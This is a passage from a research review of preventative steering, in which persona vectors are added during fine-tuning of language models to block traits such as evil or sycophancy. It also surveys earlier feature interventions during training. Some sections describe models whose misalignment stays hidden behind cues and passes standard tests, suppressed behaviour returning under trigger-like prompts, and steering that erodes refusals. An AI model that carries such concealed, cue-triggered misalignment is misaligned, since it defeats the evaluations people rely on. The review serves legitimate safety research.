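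But this overlap is only part of the cause. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from their vectors, the effects on safety shrank by about 15 to 25% in the five larger models. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the missing component.

Preventative steering should have an effect of the opposite sign, because the weights shift away from the added vector. A vector that makes a model more compliant during generation could leave it more likely to refuse after training. This would fit the hallucination results of Tang and colleagues, though they did not measure the overlap.

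A vector that changes refusal as well as the trait is entangled, which is a different problem from generic disruption. It may still suppress the trait through the intended feature. The entanglement undermines the case for mediation only if the change in refusal itself lowers the trait score. This is a realistic concern for the evil trait, because a model that refuses to answer a provocative question cannot give a malicious answer. Counting refusals among the low-scoring answers would show how much of the protection comes from refusal.

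Side effects of this kind may be hard to avoid. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which evaluates steering during generation, combines eleven side effects into one measure. It reports that side effects generally grow as steering becomes more effective, although some weak settings improve scores on things the vector does not target. An improvement in safety at low strength, like the one Tang and colleagues found, therefore does not guarantee that the vector targets what it is meant to.

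It may be possible to remove the unwanted part of a vector. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) used optimization to find a single direction whose removal restores refusal while largely keeping the intended effect. On Qwen2.5-7B, average attack success was 24.5% without steering and 35.0% with it. Removing the standard refusal direction from the vector lowered the steered rate only to 33.6%, while removing the learned direction lowered it to 15.7%. Training with a hallucination vector that has had such a direction removed would test the two explanations for Tang and colleagues' results. If attack success still fell as much as before, reduced learning would be a more likely cause than entanglement with refusal.

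## By what route does the intervention act?

The random-vector controls show that the evil vector's direction matters, but not how adding the vector protects the model. The vector might reverse the training signal along the evil direction, as the toy model assumes. It might serve as a cue, so the model learns the trait but shows it only when the vector is present. Training might also work around the vector, either by changing how later layers respond to the direction or by building the trait from other features. On current evidence, the reversed signal accounts for a limited part of the protection.

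### Forcing the training signal along the evil direction

Grant and colleagues tested the reversed signal by editing the activation gradient during training. At each token, gradient descent pushes the activation h along g = −∇L(h). With v rescaled to length 1, s = g·v is the push towards evil, and it is positive where training favours the trait. The researchers replaced g with one of these:

- Neutralized: g − sv, which has no push along v
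- Attenuated: g − sv − |s|v, which never pushes towards evil
- Amplified: g − sv + |s|v, which never pushes away from evil

Attenuation flips a token's push if it points toward evil and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The researchers made these edits at every token and after each of the model's 28 layers. They changed only the backward pass, so any effect on the finished model comes from the weight updates. Training took one pass through the evil data, or 147 optimizer steps. The table gives the resulting evil scores.

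| Training | Unedited gradient | Attenuated | Neutralized | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90.0 | 0.5 | 89.6 | 96.1 |
| Steering at ε = 2 | 23.6 | 0.4 | 43.2 | 91.5 |
| Inoculation prompts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 90.7 |

The scores with unedited gradients differ from those in the usual three-pass runs, where steering gives 33.3 and the same three inoculation prompts give 31.6.

Two of the undefended results seem to conflict. Reversing the push prevents the trait almost completely, while removing it makes no difference. Training probably doesn't need the push along v because it can produce the trait through other directions. But a steady push away from evil is strong enough to override what those directions contribute. The same edits along a random direction left undefended training between 90.2 and 91.8, so the effect is specific to the evil direction.

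Attenuation is a cleaner test than amplification because it lowered the undefended model's coherence only from 89.4 to 81.8, whereas amplification lowered it to 31.0. But when the researchers continued attenuation for three passes, the model's position along the evil direction went from −22.8 to −859.8 and its coherence fell to zero, much as in the overdosed models. Under ordinary steering, the push away from evil weakens as the weights adjust to the vector, but a forced push keeps moving the activations because it never weakens. The attenuated score of 0.5 therefore shows that the direction can control the trait, but under a harsher intervention than steering.

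Amplification can also create the trait without any malicious examples. When the researchers trained on harmless answers to the same questions and amplified the push, the evil score reached 97.7, although coherence was only 47.5. When the evil vector was also present, the score never exceeded 1.0 at any checkpoint coherent enough to count. But on the malicious data, amplification overrode steering and brought the score back up to 91.5. The difference suggests that what the model learns from the data in other directions also affects the outcome.

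### How much of the protection runs along this direction?

Steering lowered the evil score in these runs by 66.4 points, from 90.0 to 23.6. Neutralizing the gradient along the evil direction brought it back up by 19.6 points, to 43.2. This suggests that about 30% of the protection (19.6/66.4) depends on the push along that direction. The share is 27% in log-odds, so the ceiling on the scores makes little difference.

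This is not the mediated share, because the definition of an indirect effect requires holding the learned shift M at a chosen value, and neutralization does not do that. Gradients in other directions still change the weights, and those changes can move activations along v, so the neutralized model may have acquired some of the shift anyway.

The vector also stays in the forward pass. Later layers still receive the extra evil component, so the weights have to supply less of it, which changes the gradients in every other direction too. Any protection that arises this way depends on the targeted feature, but neutralization does not remove it. The 30% could therefore be well below the true mediated share. It could also be too high, because the edits apply at all 28 layers while the vector enters at only one, so they may disturb learning that steering does not affect.

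Chance variation makes the share more uncertain. Steering alone gave a score of 23.6. When the researchers combined it with edits along a random direction, which should have had no effect, the scores were 20.8, 27.8 and 31.0. If the neutralized score is off by as much as the largest of these differences, 7.4 points, the share could be anywhere from about 18% to 41%.

Grant and colleagues also measured how steering changes the gradient as a whole. For 200 evil sequences, they subtracted the gradient without the vector from the gradient with it, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the difference was largest. One direction accounted for 65.2% of the squared size of the change. Its cosine with the evil vector was only 0.254, so about 6.5% of that component's squared size lies along the vector. They calculated that at most about 8% of the total change lies along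 the evil direction. The other 92% need not all affect the trait, but much of the intervention's effect could come by other routes.

Another experiment shows that the final score is a poor guide to the training signal. The researchers measured the average shift that inoculation prompts cause in the activations at each layer, and built steering vectors from it. Adding these vectors at all layers during training gave an evil score of 13.0, compared with 31.6 for the prompts themselves. With a single prompt, the scores were 2.6 for the vectors and 1.7 for the prompt. Both methods protected the model but produced quite different gradients. The gradients under the vectors had an average cosine of 0.428 with those under the prompts, lower than the 0.665 for undefended gradients. The vectors may have overshot, since a shift added at an early layer carries through to later layers, which also receive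 their own.

### Where the activations end up

If steering protected the model only by keeping M small, models that end at the same position along the evil direction should behave alike. After the usual three passes, Grant and colleagues measured these positions on the evil training text, without vectors or inoculation prompts.

| Model | Position relative to the original | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
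| Original | 0 | 0 |
| Undefended | +5.7 | 91.7 |
| Inoculation, three prompts | +2.2 | 31.6 |
| Steering at ε = 2 | −7.0 | 33.3 |

A model's average position on the training text does not determine its behaviour. The comparison with the toy model showed that the steered model overshoots the original model's position but is still partly evil. The steered and inoculated models also score almost the same, although their positions are 9.2 units apart.

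Position along a trait's direction is still informative within one method. In experiments with the evil and sycophancy vectors, Grant and colleagues found that this position broadly tracked the trait score as they changed the vector and its strength. This is consistent with the intervention acting partly through the direction while some of the trait develops elsewhere.

The researchers took these measurements on the training text, which consists of existing malicious replies, so the projections show how each model represents malice that it reads. At test, the model has to produce its own answers, and the steered model's answers vary widely. About 30% of them scored 50 or more for evil. When asked how it would handle conflicts between groups of people, it gave answers that scored from 0 to 90. An average over fixed text cannot show whether the model is further along this direction when it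 gives malicious answers than when it gives harmless ones. Behaviour could therefore still follow the position along this direction during the test itself.

Measuring positions on the test answers would create another problem, because malicious words may raise the position regardless of why the model wrote them. Measuring at the end of the question, before the answer begins, would avoid this.

### Does the model hide the trait behind a cue?

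In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) call a trait conditionalized to a pattern if the trained model shows the trait much more strongly when a prompt contains the pattern than across varied prompts without it. They argue that conditionalization accounts for part of the apparent success of inoculation prompting.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. These prompts do not ask for the trait, so any suppression they cause should come from the change of context. The experiments used seven set-ups from earlier work on inoculation prompting.

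The effects of irrelevant prompts varied a great deal. In one set-up, a model learned pairs of traits such as French and playfulness, and irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits partly or completely. When the test also left out a neutral phrase that normally preceded each question, they suppressed both traits completely. In the experiment with insecure code, one irrelevant prompt substantially reduced broad misalignment, as did training with one ordinary system prompt and testing with another. But when a model learned to answer in Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made the traits carry over to new questions more strongly. Results from another set-up were inconclusive. Each result comes from one training run.

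Riché and Warncke think that inoculation, when it works well, mainly affects the unwanted trait, and they do not conclude that it is only conditionalization. They could not determine how much of the effect comes from the changed context. Replacing the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings usually brought back the desired trait, as expected if the model had tied that trait to the prompt's exact wording. The rewordings often brought back the unwanted trait too.

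The same concern applies to preventative steering, because the added vector is identical at every token of every example, which makes it at least as constant as a fixed prompt. The model may learn that the vector matters even though it never sees training examples without it for contrast. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained only on harmful examples, all with a trigger, still confined their broad misalignment to prompts containing the trigger.

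Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculation prompting and two other remedies can leave a model that passes standard tests for broad misalignment but behaves badly when a prompt contains cues from the harmful training data. A low misalignment score on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that the model has not learned the trait.

### Changing the system prompt

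Grant and colleagues found that the effect in their own steered models depended on the system prompt. In their main experiments, they trained and tested the models with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested the same models with Qwen's default system prompt, the steered model's evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, and the inoculated model's fell from 31.6 to 1.2. The undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points, from 91.7.

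The ceiling does not explain the difference, because the steered model's score also fell further in log-odds, by 2.3 compared with 0.7 for the undefended model. A model trained with a random vector lost 5.3 points, about as much as the undefended one, so adding just any vector does not produce the larger fall.

The system prompt is a different cue from the vector. The main test kept the system prompt and left out only the vector, yet steering had already reduced the score from 91.7 to 33.3. Changing the system prompt shows that most of the remaining evil depended on the training context, but not that the model had learned the 58 points that steering removed and tied them to the vector.

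The system prompt affects how to read the strength curves. At ε = 2, the retained fraction is 36% with the training system prompt and only about 6% with the default one. The same intervention on the same model can therefore look moderately or almost completely effective depending on the system prompt, even though the prompt has nothing to do with evil.

### What the arbitrary-cue controls can rule out

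Grant and colleagues reason that if the vector were only a cue, an unrelated vector should protect the model as well. But a random vector and the sycophancy vector left nearly all of the trait in place. They ran the same kind of control for prompts under several training recipes. Neutral instructions and random facts always left at least 92% of the undefended evil score, whether training lasted one pass or three. These results are good evidence against the simplest form of conditionalization, in which any constant feature of the training context would protect the model.

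However, a model may tie a trait more readily to a cue with a related meaning. Riché and Warncke suspect that inoculation works this way, with the prompt quickly becoming a trigger for the unwanted trait in particular, so that the model has little reason to learn a general version. Arbitrary cues cannot test that idea, and Grant and colleagues accept that their prompt controls rule out only arbitrary cues. They also found that prompts asking for sycophancy gave evil scores from 12.1 to 84.0, so an instruction that never mentions malice can sometimes suppress it strongly.

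The training data may explain some of the disagreement between the two groups. Grant and colleagues train on openly malicious examples, whereas in the insecure-code experiment broad misalignment is only a by-product. A reply under Riché and Warncke's post suggests that a change of context may weaken such by-products first. If so, the reassuring controls on openly malicious data may not apply to the cases that worry safety researchers most.

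Stronger evidence against conditionalization comes from models that were already evil before steering began. Such a model shows the trait without any vector, and training it on more evil data with a vector present should not by itself remove the trait when the vector is absent. Yet steering at ε = 2 reduced its score by 61.0 points relative to further undefended training. Three inoculation prompts reduced it by 0.7 points, and no set of one to ten prompts reduced it by more than 1.6. In a model with a milder form of the trait, single prompts did reduce the trait, but much less than steering did. Steering therefore changes the weights in a way that a cue alone would not. The projections are consistent with this, since even without the vector, the steered model's activations were further from evil than the original model's.

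Putting the vector back during the test would give an ambiguous result, because the trait can return even if the model has no conditional rule. In the toy model, which has no such rule, training at ε = 2 leaves a weight of −1, and adding the vector again brings the total to 1, the full trait. Conditionalization also predicts that harmless habits lost during steered training, such as writing in capitals, should return along with the trait.

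Testing only the cues that someone can think of is also risky. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, a prompt is more likely to bring back suppressed behaviour if it produces activations like those in the training context, and similar wording only partly predicts this. After preventative steering, the missing cue is a shift in activations, so a prompt that happens to cause a similar shift might bring out the trait even if it resembles nothing in the training data.

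### How training works around a vector

The weights can adapt to a constant vector in more than one way. Suppose the trait level in the toy model is now κ(w + ε), where κ is how strongly later layers respond to the direction. At the start κ = 1 and w = 0, and the level that fits the data is again 1. With ε = 2, training can reach this level by moving w to −1, as before, or by halving κ and leaving w at 0. After the vector is removed, the trait level is −1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Both solutions suppress the trait, but only the first changes the position of the activations. Measuring M alone would therefore miss the second, even though it also acts through the targeted direction.

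Steering the finished model at a range of strengths can distinguish a changed w from a smaller κ in the logistic formula, because changing w shifts the curve sideways, while reducing κ makes it less steep.

Bhalla and colleagues ran this kind of test for refusal, and the weakened vector described earlier fits a smaller κ. They trained models on Dolci, a public collection of response pairs with one response marked as preferred. Some preferred responses comply with harmful requests, and ordinary training on Dolci made the models refuse such requests less often. To raise refusals, the researchers steered the model while it processed the preferred responses, so the vector opposed the data. The partial recovery with a recomputed vector suggests that the refusal direction had partly moved as well as weakened.

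They then steered on the rejected responses instead, adding the refusal vector where the data were teaching the model to stop refusing, in order to explain that lesson away. This version worked better, and the refusal vector kept more of its effect in the trained model.

Reward shaping gave the most consistent results across four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. It leaves the activations alone and changes the reward r to

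r′ = r − λs

where s scores how strongly a response shows the concept and λ sets the strength. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that it works better because it changes the goal of training and lets the network choose how to reach it. Steering at one layer prescribes the path, which gives the network an incentive to fight the intervention.

In the running example, preventative steering counts as pure explaining away only up to about ε = 0.75, where the initial loss is lowest. At ε = 2, the usual strength, training counteracts the vector, so it should already favor workarounds to some extent. The route could change as strength increases, even while the trait score keeps falling smoothly.

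Grant and colleagues did not find signs that later layers had stopped responding to the evil direction at this strength. With the vector removed, the gradient cosine on evil data rose from 0.0122 before steered training to 0.0308 after it. Moving further along the direction would still have lowered the loss, so the later layers were still using it. They may still have lost some sensitivity to it, because the cosine measures how well the gradient lines up with the direction, not how large the gradient is.

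Training can also produce a blocked behaviour indirectly, by strengthening related ones. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning to write questionable fan fiction by removing the examples that matched relevant patterns, but the model still became somewhat more inclined to write it. They suggest that other examples strengthened fan fiction in general, including the unwanted kind. Something similar could explain why a steered model remains partly evil even though its activations have moved away from the evil direction. Manipulation, contempt and cruelty may each have their own features, and a single averaged vector might not cover them all.

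## What did earlier studies find by altering internal features at different stages of training?

Several years before anyone proposed preventative steering, researchers were altering internal features during training to test whether features found in trained networks had helped those networks learn. They mostly used small networks that started from random weights. In most of these studies, they added a penalty to the training loss, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu later did, rather than editing activations directly.

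### Penalizing a feature at graded strengths

Many units in an image classifier respond far more to one class of image, such as cats, than to the others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need this class selectivity. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they measured it for each unit as

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

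where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The researchers averaged it over the network and put the average into the loss:

L_total = L − α · (mean SI)

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Twenty networks were trained at each value of α, each with a different random seed. The table shows results for ResNet18, a standard image network, on a dataset with 200 classes.

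| α | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as at 0 |

Beyond −3.5, accuracy got steadily worse. Selectivity declined smoothly as the penalty grew stronger, while accuracy improved and then deteriorated. A moderate amount of selectivity may be best for accuracy, or a strong penalty may do some other kind of damage. The researchers measured selectivity at every strength, but these results cannot show which explanation is right.

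Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest strength tested, and accuracy fell to about 25% by α = 5. At a strength of 2, networks penalized for selectivity were about 6% more accurate than networks rewarded for it. An extra loss term of the same weight helped or harmed accuracy depending on its sign, which is hard to explain by disturbance alone.

A network could also satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units, which the index does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew. Experiments with persona vectors need a similar check.

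Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy. In a second network, they reduced selectivity almost to zero, and accuracy fell by only about 2%. But they applied their selectivity penalty throughout training, so they could have missed a brief need for selectivity at some stage.

### The same penalty at different times

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues looked for such a stage in ResNet-50, a larger image network. In its early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and mostly fell back over the next few. The researchers penalized selectivity in those layers at strengths from −1 to −20, starting either at the beginning of training or after five epochs.

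At a penalty strength of −1, the starting time made little difference. At −5, starting immediately gave lower accuracy than starting late, and at −10 and −20 the gap was large. A timing experiment at a single weak strength would not have shown the effect. At −20, the researchers also tried starting the penalty after one, two, three or four epochs, and these networks all did about as well as networks without a penalty. The total time under the penalty cannot explain the harm, because a delay of one epoch out of twenty removed nearly all of it.

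Ranadive and colleagues inferred that selective units are crucial in the first epoch and are later only a remnant of early training. For further evidence, they removed units from saved copies of the network. Removing the most selective units did more harm in early epochs than in later ones, while removing random units did about equal harm throughout. However, in the early and middle layers, removing random units did more harm than removing selective ones at every stage.

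Two other results weaken the case that early selectivity plays a special role. When the researchers applied the penalty for only the first four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, so missing the early peak did no permanent damage. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs also lowered accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that networks naturally learn roughly the right amount of selectivity, but any strong extra loss term might disturb a network this early in training.

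A network that guesses at random among the 1,000 classes in this dataset has a loss of about 6.9, and at α = −20 a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds another 6. By this rough estimate, removing selectivity could lower the total loss at the start of training almost as much as learning to classify images could. The researchers do not report a control with a penalty of similar size on an unrelated property, which would have served the same purpose as a random vector in an activation intervention.

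### Suppressing syntactic attention for different periods

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some of its attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This pattern appears abruptly, together with a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

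To suppress the pattern, the researchers added a penalty proportional to the largest attention weights between grammatically related words. Reversing the sign promoted the pattern. They trained three networks per condition and obtained these averages after 300,000 steps:

| Condition | Loss | Grammar (BLiMP) | Language understanding (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 1.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
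| Promoted throughout | 2.17 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.55 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention lowered the grammar score and left the language understanding score (GLUE) almost unchanged, while promoting it lowered the GLUE score and left the grammar score almost unchanged. Both interventions made the loss worse, but a general failure to learn should have lowered both scores each time. This is good evidence that syntactic attention has a specific role in grammar, although the grammar scores have standard errors of up to 0.05. The GLUE scores also come from networks that were trained further on each test, which may have repaired some of the damage.

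The evidence from timing is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues used a penalty to suppress the syntactic pattern from the start of training, removed the penalty at different steps, and compared the networks after 100,000 steps. Removing it at step 3,000 gave a slightly lower loss than using no penalty (1.75 against 1.77), and the pattern appeared sooner and more strongly. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the pattern and, when long enough, prevented its sudden rise.

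Networks performed worst when the penalty ended at around step 6,000. At that point, a suppressed network is partway through a different sudden improvement, which the researchers attribute to an alternative strategy based on more distant context. Ending the penalty later did less damage. The same dip in performance appeared when they compared the networks 50,000 steps after the penalty ended, so differences in recovery time do not explain it.

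If the lack of syntactic attention were the only harm, suppressing it for longer should never give a better result than suppressing it briefly. The dip suggests that abruptly changing the loss while a network is reorganizing is itself harmful. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that a misstep by the optimizer at such a moment can do lasting damage. The study's most striking timing effect may therefore not be specific to syntactic attention.

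The learning rate also rises over the first 10,000 steps. If it rises linearly, extending the suppression from 3,000 to 6,000 steps quadruples the sum of the learning rates over the suppressed steps.

The benefit of brief suppression was gone after 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues sometimes call the sensitive phase a critical learning period, but elsewhere they reject the term because the network acquires the pattern as soon as the penalty ends. They also acknowledge that the penalty may affect something closely tied to syntactic attention. The grammar score always jumped after the attention pattern did, even when they shifted the pattern's timing, which supports their interpretation.

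Across 25 networks that differed only in their random seeds, the strength of the syntactic pattern did not correlate significantly with the grammar score, so observation alone would not have revealed the connection between them.

### Forcing parts of a circuit

When a penalty ends, the activations stay where they are until further training moves them, whereas removing an added vector shifts them immediately. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a method they call clamping. From the first training step, they overwrote chosen activations with the values that a perfect circuit would produce, while training adjusted the rest of the network. Unlike clamping, steering leaves the activations free to vary.

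They applied it to induction heads, which let a transformer continue a pattern that has occurred earlier in the text. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the natural continuation is 0, because 0 followed A the first time. Finding it takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each position. The position of 0 now also carries information about A.
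2. At the final A, an induction head in the second layer attends to the position that carries the matching information and copies the token there, 0, to the output.

Each head is of little use without the other. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues linked the formation of these heads to a sudden drop in language models' loss.

Singh and colleagues reproduced the drop in two-layer transformers with eight heads per layer. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, then a query character that matched one of them, and the network had to label the query. Accuracy stayed at 50%, the result of guessing between the two labels, then jumped to 99.99%.

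Removing heads from the finished network was a misleading test of their importance. Several second-layer heads did the same job, so removing any one of them made almost no difference. Even removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1%, although that head reached 98% on its own. When the researchers trained networks with only one second-layer head, each head could learn the task, but more slowly. The extra heads had therefore sped up learning, even though the finished network didn't need them.

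For the clamping experiments, they used one second-layer head and supplied different parts of the circuit:

| Part supplied | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Similar |
| All of the first layer's work | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
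| First layer's work and copying | Almost smooth decline |
| Finding the matching position, including the first layer's work | Smooth decline without a plateau |

A toy model explains the plateau. Suppose a network has to learn three vectors a, b and c by minimizing

L = ½ Σᵢⱼₖ (a*ᵢ b*ⱼ c*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

where the starred vectors are the correct values. The gradient for each vector contains the other two as factors. If all three start near zero, each one learns slowly until the others have grown. Fixing two at their correct values removes the delay, and the third then improves smoothly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the drop in their transformers arises from three interacting parts: the first layer's work, the matching and the copying.

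They then examined which part determines when the drop happens. More kinds of character delayed the drop, and so did more labels. With the other parts clamped, more kinds of character slowed the matching but not the copying, and more labels did the reverse. A general change in learning speed would not produce this pattern, so the result supports a specific cause for each delay.

In several checks, the details of an intervention strongly affected the results. When the researchers first tried reusing first-layer weights from a trained network, the speed of learning depended heavily on whether those weights came from the same random seed. Forcing one or a few first-layer heads to attend to the previous token had little effect, whichever heads they chose, but forcing all eight slowed learning severely.

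They also supplied the matching part to saved copies of a normally trained network. The loss again dropped suddenly, whereas copying improves smoothly when the network trains with the clamp on. Testing only snapshots of ordinary training would therefore have missed the difference.

Clamping in this study was all or nothing and lasted throughout training, so the results don't show how the effect varies with the clamp's strength or timing. The clamp on the first layer also made the task somewhat easier by separating information that the network normally has to separate itself, which may account for some of the faster learning.

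Research on altering features during training has continued. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, covers interventions on how those mechanisms form as a separate topic.

### Critical periods without a targeted feature

In animals, a critical period is a stage of development in which a temporary deficit does permanent harm. For example, a kitten deprived of sight in one eye early in life may never see normally with that eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found something similar in image classifiers. They trained the classifiers on blurred images for a number of epochs, then on sharp images for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as normal.

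They also blurred the training images for 40 epochs at a time, starting at different points in training. Blurring did the most harm when it started around epoch 30, while the network was still improving rapidly, and little or no harm when it started late. Because the researchers disturbed the data rather than a chosen feature, these results don't show when the network acquires a particular feature.

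*Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) found that the effects of two standard training aids depend on when they are applied. Weight decay continually shrinks the weights, and data augmentation adds randomly cropped and mirrored images. In 200-epoch training runs, stopping either one after about 100 epochs did not raise the test error, but delaying weight decay by 50 epochs raised it from 5% to 7%. When each was applied for only 50 epochs, weight decay helped most near the start, while data augmentation helped about equally over much of training.

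The falling learning rate could explain part of this pattern. In the main runs of Golatkar and colleagues, the rate fell by 3% per epoch, so the first 50 epochs contain 78% of the sum of all the learning rates. They found similar effects when the rate fell in steps, but their test with a constant rate was inconclusive because the network did not converge. Achille and colleagues found a critical period for blur at a constant rate, though it was longer. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) also reports periods of similar shape at a constant rate. A falling learning rate therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and these networks, unlike the toy model with one weight, seem to be path dependent.

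The effects of blur and weight decay depend strongly on timing, even though neither targets an internal feature. Sensitivity to timing is therefore not enough to establish that an internal feature mediates an effect. The crossovers in the grammar and induction-head experiments are more informative because different interventions affected different abilities.

The kind of disturbance used as a control in the same training window matters. Achille and colleagues found that turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels had no lasting effect, however late they corrected the images or labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, although noise destroys far more information. They suggest that blur falsely teaches the network that images have no fine detail, while noise teaches it nothing about images. The size of a disturbance is therefore a poor guide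 to its lasting effect. Even if a random vector is harmless, another untargeted disturbance of the same size may not be.

These networks were also learning their first useful features during the sensitive periods. A chat model already has useful features before fine-tuning begins, so it may not have a comparable period.

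## When during fine-tuning does the intervention take effect?

Most of what researchers know about timing in language models comes from runs that kept the steering vector on throughout fine-tuning. In these runs, steering affects the trait score early, then counteracts the trait less as training continues. Starting steering after the model has learned the trait can also produce nearly the same result. Nobody seems to have tested turning the vector off halfway through.

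### The trait score during a steered run

Grant and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps while training Qwen2.5-7B on the evil data, and scored each one without the steering vector. With steering at ε = 2, the evil score rose early and then levelled off, ending at 33.3. With three inoculation prompts, it rose gradually throughout training and ended at 31.6. Because the final scores were close, a test only at the end of training would have missed the difference in timing.

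The plateau is evidence against the idea that steering is a generic disruption that only slows learning. If it were, the score should keep climbing throughout training, as it does in the toy model. The falling learning rate would eventually flatten any curve, but the score flattened while the rate was still high.

The effect of inoculation prompts looks more like slowed learning. On the evil data in capitals, the model trained with three prompts scored 9% as high on evil as the undefended model after one pass and 35% as high after three passes. For capitals, the figures were 9% and 51%. The only steering comparison across durations uses separate runs, which ended with trait scores of 23.6 after one pass and 33.3 after three. The trait may therefore still rise slowly under steering, although runs that should have been equivalent differed by up to 7 points.

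The early rise is puzzling because, at ε = 2, the pressure along the evil direction points away from the trait from the first step, so the toy model predicts no rise. The model probably acquires the remaining third of the trait quickly through other directions, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show how quickly. By step 50, the run has already used 19% of its total learning rate summed over all steps, which is a rough measure of how far training can move the weights.

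### How the training pressure fades

At each checkpoint, Grant and colleagues measured the gradient cosine on the same weights with and without the vector. Positive values mean training pushes towards the trait. The table's rows for capitals and pirate speech are from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Steered run | With vector, start | With vector, end | Without vector, start | Without vector, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
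| Evil, Qwen2.5-7B | −0.0226 | −0.0040 | 0.0122 | 0.0308 |
| Evil, Qwen2.5-14B | −0.0258 | −0.0049 | 0.0112 | 0.0263 |
| Evil, Qwen3-4B | −0.0240 | −0.0087 | 0.0186 | 0.0371 |
| Pirate speech | −0.0530 | −0.0041 | 0.0233 | 0.0390 |
| Capitals | −0.0247 | −0.0041 | 0.0055 | 0.0998 |

With the vector present, the push away from the trait shrinks by 64% to 92%. The small negative cosine that remains is probably typical of a nearly finished run, whatever the method, rather than a sign of leftover opposition. Undefended training on the evil data also ends with a small negative cosine (−0.0041), as does training with inoculation prompts (−0.0047).

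This fits the simple account of steering, in which the weights adjust until they offset the vector. In that account, most of the adjustment along the direction happens early, and afterwards the vector mainly holds the weights in place. The model's position along the evil direction also settled in the second half of training. That half contains only 26% of the summed learning rate, but this is about three quarters of the total for a complete one-pass run, so the weights could have moved further.

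Spanish is again an exception. With the Spanish vector present, the cosine fell from 0.0030 to −0.0224 during training, so the opposing pressure grew. The starting value is a poor guide because of the flat stretch in this vector's loss curve.

### What might happen if the vector went off early

The last column of the table suggests that the protection depends on keeping the vector on. If the vector were turned off and training continued on the same data, the data would probably push the weights towards the trait again, and the trait would return, though this is untested.

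If steering were switched off partway through training, how much of the trait returned would depend on how much learning was left. In the three-pass runs, the learning rate peaks at step 13 and falls linearly to zero at step 439. The last 50 steps contain about 1% of the summed learning rate, so switching off steering that late would probably change little. Switching it off at about step 190 would leave as much summed learning rate as a complete one-pass run, which raised the evil score from 0 to 90 without steering. This comparison is only approximate because the steered weights would start further from the trait than the original weights did.

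Experiments that switch the training data instead of the vector give some indirect support. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model stayed aligned through the second risky phase, but the safe phase's apparent protection came largely from its answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second risky phase made the model misaligned again.

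Further training can also restore a behaviour without undoing the change that suppressed it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that when steering was built into models' weights, for example to remove refusals, fine-tuning brought the suppressed behaviour back even though the edit to the weights remained. If the same happened after preventative steering, the trait could return while the model's position along the trait direction stayed low.

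Leaving an intervention on does not guarantee lasting protection. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence suggesting that when misalignment returned under their penalty, the model had shifted to other features or layers that served a similar purpose.

### Starting after the model has learned the trait

The closest thing to a timing experiment on preventative steering is Grant and colleagues' work on models that had already learned the trait. If the vector worked only by blocking the trait as it formed, it should have little effect on a model that already has the trait.

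The fully evil model ended close to where the original model did at every strength tested on both, as the toy model predicts. At ε = 2, for example, it fell to about 30, compared with 33.3 for the original model. These results show no sign of a critical period during which steering must be applied.

Using models with a weaker form of the trait, the researchers also varied how long training on evil data lasted before steering began. The table gives evil scores, and the inoculation column averages six runs, each with a single fixed prompt.

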